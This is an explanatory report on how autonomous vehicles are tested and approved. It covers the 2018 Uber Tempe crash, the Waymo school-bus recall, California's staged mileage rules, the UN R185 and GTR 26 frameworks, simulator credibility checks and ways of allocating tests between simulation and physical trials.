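Developers may return to the track after they have started testing on roads. Waabi already had trucks hauling freight in Texas with people aboard when it first ran one with nobody inside, in October 2025. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) explains that this run took place on a closed course, after a safety assessment and before any attempt at driverless runs on public roads. Removing the human from the cab sharply raises the risk, so it makes sense to do it first where there is no traffic.

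California law requires testing to follow this order. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced its current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules set a minimum mileage for each phase of testing and opened the state's roads to heavy autonomous trucks for the first time.

| Stage | Human on board to take over? | Minimum for light vehicles | Minimum for heavy vehicles |
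|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Yes | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Commercial service | No | 100,000 miles in total beforehand | 1,000,000 miles in total beforehand |

At least 200,000 of a heavy vehicle's miles must be in California, according to *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Manufacturers must also prepare a safety case and get a modified permit when they make certain changes.

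The minimum test mileages for cars are low. At $1.60 a mile, a safety driver for the first 50,000 miles costs $80,000. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would average 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, and an autonomous car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without one. So the mileage rule can stop a developer from skipping a stage, and it may expose a very bad system, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from elsewhere.

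SAE International's J3018, a voluntary guideline for testing prototypes on public roads, includes advice on training safety drivers, whom it calls in-vehicle fallback test drivers. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, part of it on a closed course, so a lack of training does not explain the Tempe crash.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, when she was about 107 metres away.

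| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and moving along the next lane |
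| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The safety driver turned the steering wheel |

The software had enough time to detect that the woman was crossing. But whenever it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without those positions it could not calculate that she was moving sideways, so it relied on assumptions about each type of object: vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and unknown objects would stay where they were.

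By the time the software predicted a collision, its emergency braking rules allowed it to do almost nothing. After the one-second delay, it could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained.

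The tyres had enough grip for much harder braking. Police tests at the site found that the car could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. The woman was about 22 metres ahead when the software detected the emergency. If the brakes had taken an assumed 0.3 seconds to respond and had then worked at full strength, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39.

The safety driver was supposed to intervene long before this. According to records from the streaming service, a television programme was playing on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the collision and didn't look up until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds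 to notice the woman and react, probably enough to avoid hitting her or to reduce the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had removed or neglected several other protections:

- Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two operators. Uber cut this to one, partly so that it could run more cars.
- A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. They found 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and there is no evidence that they ever checked this operator's recordings.
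- The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests.

Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before testing began, so nobody outside Uber was likely to notice these gaps. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain in an application how they will manage crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before granting a permit.

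After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its standard braking system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. When Thatcham sent a standard XC90 towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal. Uber ran a later version of its own software in simulation, and the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so this result is good evidence that they fixed the fault, but not that they would have caught the next one.

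A similar track test before the crash might well have exposed the problem, and Uber already had the equipment. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare its human operators for jaywalking pedestrians, but its software did not account for jaywalking.

Uber's fleet had encountered this situation before. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber did not correct the software despite all that driving. Testers can find a weakness through road driving only if they examine how the car behaved, including when nothing bad happened.

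### Why supervision weakens as the software improves

The NTSB reviewed decades of research on how people monitor automated machines, from air traffic control to ships, and concluded that they do it very poorly. They are especially likely to miss failures in systems that seldom fail. A safety driver who has had nothing to do for a month begins to trust the car and watches it less closely than one who has to correct it every few minutes. Uber's operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road without incident.

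Suppose an early system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert safety driver fails to correct 1% of them. One mistake gets through every 10,000 miles. The developer then makes the software a hundred times better, so it makes one mistake every 10,000 miles. At 25 mph, the safety driver now waits ten weeks of full-time driving between mistakes, gets bored, and misses 20% of them. One gets through every 50,000 miles, so the car and driver together are only five times safer. These figures are invented, but the research implies that supervised driving gets safer more slowly than the software does.

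The same example shows why even an attentive safety driver doesn't make an early trial safe. Human drivers in the United States crash about once every 300,000 miles. Many uncorrected mistakes would cause no crash, but if there were one every 10,000 miles, the test car would match the human crash rate even if only one in 30 of them caused a crash.

Attentive safety drivers also have to decide when to act. For example, a test car approaching a pedestrian at 40 km/h should begin braking about 21 metres away to stop comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared. Unlike someone driving an ordinary car, the safety driver waits for the car to brake and can't tell that anything is wrong until it doesn't. If the driver then takes one second to brake hard, the car stops just under 2 metres short of the pedestrian, but if it takes a second and a half, the car hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h.

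Road tests would be safer if safety drivers intervened earlier, but in many of them engineers would then not learn what the car was about to do. To find out, they have to let the situation develop, which leaves the driver less time to react.

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A camera can show that a safety driver is looking at the road, but not whether the driver understands what is about to happen. The lower speed may have been the most dependable change, because a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

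### The case for driving on roads early

To build a realistic simulator, developers need measurements from real roads, such as how often pedestrians step out, how much room drivers leave and how a wet street appears in a particular lidar's data. Road driving also turns up situations that no engineer would have thought to simulate, so a programme that begins with years of simulation may spend them on the wrong problems.

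Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths and injuries. Waymo's estimate of 841 injury crashes avoided would be smaller if the company had started later. But this argument depends on the vehicles being safer than human drivers when they are released, and a developer with early software has no grounds for assuming that.

Waymo's history fits the case for early road driving. Waymo began supervised driving on roads in 2009, eleven years before it opened a driverless service to the public, and it used the recordings to build simulations.

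Tesla gathers data from cars it has already sold, whose owners supervise while its driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes. Because the owners buy the cars and supervise them for free, Tesla can collect recordings from a much larger fleet than it could afford to staff, and cost is largely removed as a reason to delay road testing. Safety is still a reason to delay, because customers have no training as test drivers and are as prone to complacency as Uber's operator. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018.

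A lot of data collection doesn't require an ADS to control the car. Uber had people drive sensor-equipped cars to map its test routes, which is about as risky as ordinary driving. A developer can also run new software in the background while a person drives, then compare its outputs with the driver's actions. Like log replay, this is not a closed-loop test, but the software can't endanger anyone because it doesn't control the car.

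The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for driverless testing than for data collection. Supervised autonomous driving is the contested case, because the software controls the car, its mistakes can endanger other road users, and public safety depends on a supervisor whose attention is known to fade. The NTSB asked for several layers of protection around such tests, rather than an end to them, so that one distracted person could not cause a death.

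### Waabi's simulation-first approach

Waabi, founded in 2021, is the best-known attempt to do much of the work in simulation before driving many miles. It still moved onto public roads fairly soon. It formed a partnership with Uber Freight in 2023, and by late 2025 its trucks were regularly carrying loads between Dallas and Houston, as BetaKit's *Waabi’s self-driving system now powers Volvo’s new autonomous truck* reports. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, said then that the company would keep an observer in the cab until a truck with fully redundant hardware, including backups for parts such as the brakes and steering, was ready.

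In September 2026, Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said the driving system was ready to be deployed "today". He expected Volvo to finish validating the truck by the end of the year and the first deployment in Texas to come by early 2027, according to *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026). On 5 October, Volvo (2026) announced that the two companies had already started autonomous operation in Texas for their first customer, Warp. By 2 December, Waabi's trucks were also delivering materials to a data-centre site in West Texas.

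*Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* (2026) calls those deliveries autonomous but does not mention whether anyone rides in the cab. Given Urtasun's condition and Volvo's schedule, an observer may well still be on board. Volvo is following a similar timetable with another developer, Aurora. Those trucks have been hauling freight in Texas with safety drivers, and Aurora plans to run them with nobody behind the wheel in the first quarter of 2027, according to Carrier Atlas. A truck described as autonomous can therefore earn money while its developer is still at the supervised stage.

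Waabi also claims that its software needs less preparation for each new road. According to Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute* (2026), the company tested a truck over 300 miles without first simulating the route or training the software on it. The test demonstrates flexibility but is weak evidence of safety, because even 300 miles without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 100 miles.

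It is too early to tell whether starting with simulation leads to safer vehicles, because judging that would require crash rates from driverless trucks over many millions of miles, and Waabi's trucks have not driven nearly enough. Development times are also hard to compare. Waabi reached commercial work about five years after its founding, while Waymo took eleven years to reach public driverless service, but Waabi started twelve years later, with far better computers and machine learning, and drives mainly freight routes in one state.

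### A fault that appeared after five years of driverless service

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers generally have to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, then drove on too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off. The dangerous behaviour came from the interaction between these two parts of the software, neither of which was new in purpose.

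Waymo released the update widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

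Whatever tests Waymo ran on the August release missed the fault, and five years of public driverless service had not revealed it. A stopped school bus is easy to stage on a track or in a simulator, but a test would have caught this fault only if the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus and the test ran long enough for the car to move off. In a shorter test, the car would have passed because it stopped correctly.

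The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including Waymo's. Nobody was hurt.

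On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix was complete. School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though most schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation.

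NHTSA has not yet established why the incidents continued. If wrong answers from remote assistants caused some of them, better driving software alone would not prevent a repeat. Waymo would also have to test the assistants, with the same video, time pressure and workload as on an ordinary school morning.

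## What evidence do regulators accept?

Regulators increasingly accept a combination of simulator, track and public-road results, as long as the manufacturer explains how they support its claim that a vehicle is safe. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global framework of this kind for automated driving. In March, an official who helped lead the drafting had told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

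### One set of requirements, two legal routes

The forum, known as WP.29, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but China, Japan and the United States also take part. It issued the same technical requirements in two forms, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* compares. UN Regulation 185 (R185) is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Countries that apply R185 recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for countries to write into their own law. It works with either type approval or self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle complies.

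R185 covers UNECE vehicle categories from small four-wheelers to heavy trucks and buses, but it is not yet in force. According to United Nations (2026), the UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, which does not match the treaty procedure. GTR 26 has no effect in a country until that country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should begin its own adoption process, and that a party that can't adopt the text must tell the forum why.

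### What the manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is the set of processes it uses to find and control hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors from inside and outside the company check this system periodically, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global technical regulation (GTR). Such an audit would have found, without any testing of the car, that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department in 2018.

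A safety case connects the evidence to a claim. For a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the claim might be that the car avoids anyone who steps out far enough away for a careful driver to stop. That claim could depend on three findings, and it fails if any of them is wrong. Logs from public roads could show that the car slows down beside parked vans. Track tests with a dummy could show that its sensors detect a half-hidden person in time. Simulated runs, checked against measured braking, could show that the car then stops.

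The draft GTR also set some general performance rules. For example, an ADS must not cause a collision, and when it can't avoid one, it must aim to reduce its severity. Uber's 2018 software would have broken the rule on severity, because it held back hard braking unless it could prevent the collision altogether.

Autonomous vehicles must be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a higher standard than the average driver reflected in most crash statistics. Under draft wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it applies this standard, and no approach is presumed better than another. This gives manufacturers wide discretion. At 40 km/h, for example, a hypothetical driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking travels 8 metres before doing so, while one who takes 1.5 seconds travels 17. A manufacturer that assumes the slower driver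 can therefore class many more collisions as unavoidable.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so the European Commission has studied possible warning signs. A summary listed with UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) describes the Commission's work on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such a measure could show that a new software release makes a fleet drive too close to other cars. It would probably miss a fault like the one that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school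 buses, since a car can do that without following anyone closely.

### How much of the ODD do the tests cover?

R185 requires manufacturers to test for normal driving, critical situations and failures. A pedestrian waiting in plain view at the kerb is a normal situation, one who steps out from behind a van is a critical one, and a camera that stops working as the pedestrian appears is a failure. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, which require the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" and assessors to check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims.

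R185 lists real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence, so a well-described record of road driving can support a safety case. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than the paragraphs it quotes when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence under R185.

Sifakis's objection that driving has no accepted coverage criterion also still applies, because R185 leaves each manufacturer to propose its own. Li and colleagues describe existing test methods as fragmented, so regulators had no agreed measure to adopt. The earlier grid of 6,000 pedestrian tests used 10 walking speeds and 10 distances. If a manufacturer used only three of each, the grid would shrink to 540 tests, and running them all would give 100% coverage. Those tests would cover only 9% of the original grid, so an assessor has to judge the choice of grid as well as the coverage score.

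### Checking a simulator step by step

A car can pass a test in simulation and then fail on a track, so an authority has to know how far to trust the simulator. The documented check for this is called a credibility assessment. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) give voluntary guidance on it in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The guidance starts with how the simulator is managed, then covers its description, verification, validation and a final assessment. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, also has principles for assessing virtual toolchains, which consist of a simulator and the models and programs connected to it.

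Suppose a developer wants to use simulation results as evidence that its car stops for pedestrians on dry streets at up to 50 km/h. The figures in this example are invented.

Management concerns the people and data behind the simulator. If the tyre model came from measurements of an earlier car with narrower tyres, the stopping distances could be wrong by a metre and the results would still look normal. The developer also has to track versions, because if it validates one release of the simulator and runs its safety tests on the next, it has no evidence that the two agree.

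An amendment to GTR 26, proposed in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For example, the scope might be braking on dry asphalt from 20 to 50 km/h, and a limitation might be that the camera model doesn't reproduce low sun. A pass in simulated rain or at sunset would then be outside the scope and count for very little.

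Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, not whether those equations describe a real car. Engineers can halve the time step from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds and see if the stopping distance stays nearly the same. They can also repeat a run to check that it gives the same result, or change one input at a time to see which ones affect the result. In a stop from 40 km/h, reducing the braking from 8 to 7.2 metres per second squared adds 86 centimetres to the stopping distance, so the developer needs to measure tyre grip accurately.

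About 11 of the 30 pages on credibility in the European guidance cover validation, which means comparing the simulator with physical tests. A developer might stage 20 stops on a track, reproduce each one in the simulator and compare where the cars end up. These should not be the stops it used to tune the brake model, because a close match would then show only that the tuning had worked. The comparison might find that the physical car stops an average of 30 centimetres further on than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres in the difference.

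The developer can now put a margin on its simulated results. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of physical stops will end less than a metre beyond the simulated position. Stopping 2 metres short of the pedestrian in simulation therefore leaves enough room, but a car that stops only 50 centimetres short in simulation would hit the pedestrian in about 31% of physical runs. The developer has to test that scenario on the track.

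Regulators have not agreed how large such margins should be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules, separate UN talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations have not resolved credibility levels, uncertainty or safety margins.

The UN requirement for credible test environments applies to more than virtual tools, and physical tests need the same scrutiny. If a track test's results vary as widely as the Lincoln's did in Fremont and colleagues' pedestrian scenario, an assessor could reasonably discount a single pass.

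### A standard for simulators

Until recently, each manufacturer and authority had to devise its own way to judge a simulator. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the release of ISO/PAS 34506:2026. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, led the standard's development. It qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: how it performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it.

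A simulator that does well in one respect can still be unreliable in another. It might reproduce every stop measured on the test track, but if its developers keep no record of their changes, next month's version could behave differently. Even an accurate, carefully built simulator can give misleading results if a tester uses its dry-road tyre model for an icy street.

Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under R185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Qualifying a simulator also doesn't show that the car is safe, since a good simulator may well show that it is dangerous. The standard may have to change as simulators do, and Daniel Quirke of Wayve, who contributed to it, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. Learned world models are an obvious one to add.

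### Tests that the assessor chooses

Under the new framework, assessors can run their own confirmatory tests to check whether the vehicle behaves as the manufacturer's safety case claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the rule in R185, suggests that assessors choose scenarios based on the system's description, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. The tests may be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For a car limited to dry roads, for example, an assessor could wet the track and see whether the ADS detects that it is outside its ODD.

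Confirmatory tests can be virtual, but the Commission expects them to stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. The statement of limits can help regulators check this. A virtual test on the manufacturer's own simulator is a weaker check than a track test, because it repeats any error in the simulator's model of the car.

Confirmatory tests are spot checks. If 5% of the passes in a manufacturer's safety case are wrong, 20 confirmatory tests drawn at random from all the passes have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%. Assessors can improve these odds by choosing scenarios close to the pass mark, where the Lincoln's simulator was most likely to be wrong. But 20 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% in situations like those tested, so most of the case for approval has to come from the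 manufacturer's evidence.

### Do model cars count?

R185's three pillars are virtual, track and real-world tests. Miniature testbeds are not among them, nor are they a separate step in the European guidance for assessing a simulator or one of the three levels of ISO/PAS 34506.

A manufacturer could still mention miniature tests in a safety case, perhaps to explain how it discovered that a priority rule left two cars waiting for each other. It would have to show that the relevant ratios of speed, delay and acceleration matched those of the full-size car. Even then, an authority would probably want to see the corrected rule work on that car, so for approval the miniature test would mostly serve as a record of how engineers found the fault.

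### Europe, China and the United States

National and regional rules differ mainly in who has to be convinced before a vehicle goes on sale.

| Rules | How a vehicle gets to market | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | An authority approves the vehicle type | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An authority approves the ADS | In force since 2022, later amended |
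| China's GB 44721-2026 | The vehicle must meet a mandatory national standard | Issued in August 2026, in force from 1 July 2027 |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies that it meets general vehicle standards | No binding federal standard specific to ADSs |

The EU had its own approval rules four years before the UN framework. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) originally covered vehicles operating in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The Joint Research Centre has extended its guidance, starting with safety management and remote management in early 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

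Unlike the UN framework, the EU regulation has a footnote suggesting a possible numerical criterion for launching an ADS, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the US rate for human drivers. By the zero-failure bound, no developer could show this with 95% confidence before launch, because it would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

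China's representative told the UN working group in January that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. A proposed revision of China's road traffic law would also make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed while the ADS is driving, 肖 reports. That would give companies a financial reason to test traffic rules thoroughly, whatever the approval standard requires.

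The United States supported the GTR but will almost certainly not copy its text into federal rules, according to Sidley. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a flexible safety case does not meet that requirement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management, safety cases and advanced test methods. It is taking comments until July 2027. For now, states such as California, which issues permits in stages, decide much of what a company must show before launch. After launch, NHTSA can still investigate a vehicle and seek a recall.

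### Who checks the manufacturer's evidence?

Under the UN framework, the manufacturer writes the safety case, builds or buys the simulator, proposes the coverage targets and runs most of the tests. It knows its vehicle better than anyone, but it also gains the most from approval. Sifakis raises a related concern about the United States, where he says companies publish their own mileage figures without clear rules on how to prove safety. Sifakis, who advises a Chinese robotaxi company, prefers China's approach of writing rules and testing for compliance, even if it slows the technology down.

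A manufacturer can mislead assessors without lying. Suppose a car fails a certain scenario in 30% of runs, and its engineers run each test up to three times, assuming that any failure is a glitch. They will get at least one pass 97% of the time. If they submit only the pass, the assessor won't know that the car often fails. Assessors can guard against this by asking for the records of every run, including the failures, and by having their own engineers who can read them.

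One alternative is a fixed test that an independent laboratory runs the same way on every vehicle. The results would be easy to compare and hard for a manufacturer to present selectively, but a company that knows the test in advance can design for it. Volkswagen did this with diesel emissions, using software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. A developer of automated driving systems could design for a test without such software, by training its system on hundreds of variations of the published pedestrian test. The car would then pass without being much better at noticing a child on a scooter.

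Fixed tests also miss dangers that nobody has written down. According to guidance from the University of York, tests based on known triggers are poorly suited to showing that a system can withstand unknown ones, and some testing with real vehicles, on tracks and open roads, will always be necessary. One example is Waymo's school-bus fault, which a short test would have missed.

These are good reasons to require more than a published test, but not to rely on the manufacturer alone. R185 allows authorities to run confirmatory tests that the manufacturer can't predict, which are harder to game than published tests and more independent than the safety case. How much protection they give will depend on how many tests authorities run and how well they choose them. There is no record to judge this by until the regulation takes effect.

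In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end driving systems, whose decisions are difficult to reproduce or trace to a cause, according to UNECE. A manufacturer can't easily support separate claims about how such a system detects a pedestrian and plans a stop, so the safety case would depend more on tests of the whole car. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the framework but calls it a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

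## How can a developer divide tests among the methods?

A developer should start with each claim in the safety case and work out which parts of the test must be real to support it. For example, the claim that a car can stop from 40 km/h within 12 metres concerns its tyres and brakes, while the claim that the planner decides to brake when a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead concerns its software. A track test can support both claims, but a simulation can support the second for about a thousandth of the price. A developer who starts with the tool, such as a newly built simulator, will tend to test whatever that tool does well.

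Adding physical parts doesn't automatically strengthen the evidence. In their mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues judge each comparison against the claim it was meant to support, not by how many of its six components were real.

### Matching a test case to a set-up

Steimle and colleagues published an eight-step method for assigning test cases to test set-ups. Its main logic fits into four steps, shown here for the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van:

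1. List what the test case needs. To find out whether the car stops in time, the tester needs accurate braking, realistic delays and a pedestrian who becomes visible at the right moment. Realistic shop fronts don't matter.
2. Drop every set-up that can't supply those things. Log replay goes, because the car's braking has to change what happens next. So does a simulator whose tyre model is valid only for gentle braking.
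3. Choose the cheapest set-up that remains.
4. After the run, check that every model stayed within the range in which it is valid. If the car also swerved, and engineers had checked the tyre model only for braking in a straight line, the result doesn't count and the test moves to a better set-up.

Which set-up is cheapest depends on how many tests will share its fixed cost. If a simulator already exists, its fixed cost has been paid, so only the cost per run matters.

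The second step works only if the developer knows what each set-up can and can't reproduce. As a safeguard, testers can repeat a sample of the tests on a more realistic set-up. If 60 randomly chosen tests that passed in simulation all pass on the track, the zero-failure bound puts the share of simulated passes that are wrong below about 5%. Testers should also recheck some results close to the pass mark, but count them separately because they are not a random sample.

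SUNRISE, an EU-funded project that finished in August 2025, developed a similar procedure as part of a larger safety framework. Its final version covers virtual, hybrid and physical tests and can reassign scenarios as results come in, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, automated part of the matching. They describe the ODD in a form that a computer can read, then rate each test environment as low, medium or high on four attributes:

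- how well it protects people from the hazards of the test;
- how complex a test it can handle;
- how faithfully it reproduces the surroundings and other road users;
- how close the tested system is to the version that will go into production.

Each test case has minimum ratings for the same attributes, and the program rejects any environment that falls short. The researchers tried it on a truck that reverses into a loading bay while a camera on the building checks that the area behind the truck is clear. Glare from a low sun can hide a person from the camera. For a test of this glare, the program rejected the CARLA simulator and accepted a set-up with a model truck, in which real sunlight falls on a real camera.

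The program could reject CARLA only because the researchers had written CARLA's weakness into the rules. They lowered its rating whenever the sun was no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a certain direction. The program can apply these rules consistently to thousands of tests, but it can't find a weakness that nobody has noticed. It also leaves out cost, so a developer still has to choose among the environments it accepts.

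In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) applied a shortened version of the whole SUNRISE process to the reversing truck. They ran 200 simulations from different starting positions and 17 tests with a 1:14 model truck, including 16 from the most awkward positions. The paths looked similar, but the stopping positions did not agree as well. In repeated runs from one position, the simulated trailer's average error along its direction of travel was 27 centimetres, while the model's was 3 millimetres, or about 4 centimetres at full size. The researchers suggest that the simulated truck's greater momentum may explain the difference.

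The study used recordings of a full-size Volvo truck parking but never ran the automated reversing software on the truck, so the results can't show which of the two stopping errors is closer to what a full-size truck would produce. In a commercial programme, the difference between those errors would be a good reason to pay for a few full-size runs.

### Using cheap tests to reduce the number of expensive ones

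A developer can learn more from the same budget by running some tests both physically and in simulation, rather than assigning each test to one set-up and treating the results separately. The developer can then use the simulator to correct for luck in the choice of physical tests.

Suppose a developer picks 100 pedestrian situations at random and stages them on a track. The car stops an average of 1.8 metres short of the pedestrian. In simulations of the same situations, it stops an average of 2.1 metres short. The developer then simulates 10,000 more situations from the same mix, and the average is 2.4 metres. So the 100 track situations happened to be harder than usual, by 0.3 metres in the simulator. The developer can add about 90% of that difference to the track result, which gives an estimate of about 2.07 metres for the car's average on the track across the whole mix.

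Statisticians call this the method of control variates. With n paired tests and N further simulations, the estimate is

ȳ + b × (X̄ − x̄)

where ȳ is the average real result, x̄ is the average simulated result in the same n situations, X̄ is the average of the N further simulations and b is a weight. A simulator that is always 30 centimetres too optimistic does no harm, because the error appears in both X̄ and x̄ and cancels out. What matters is whether the simulated result rises and falls with the real one.

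The correlation r measures this. It is 1 if the real result is an exact straight-line function of the simulated one and rises with it, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them. With the best choice of b, the variance of the estimate is

(s²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

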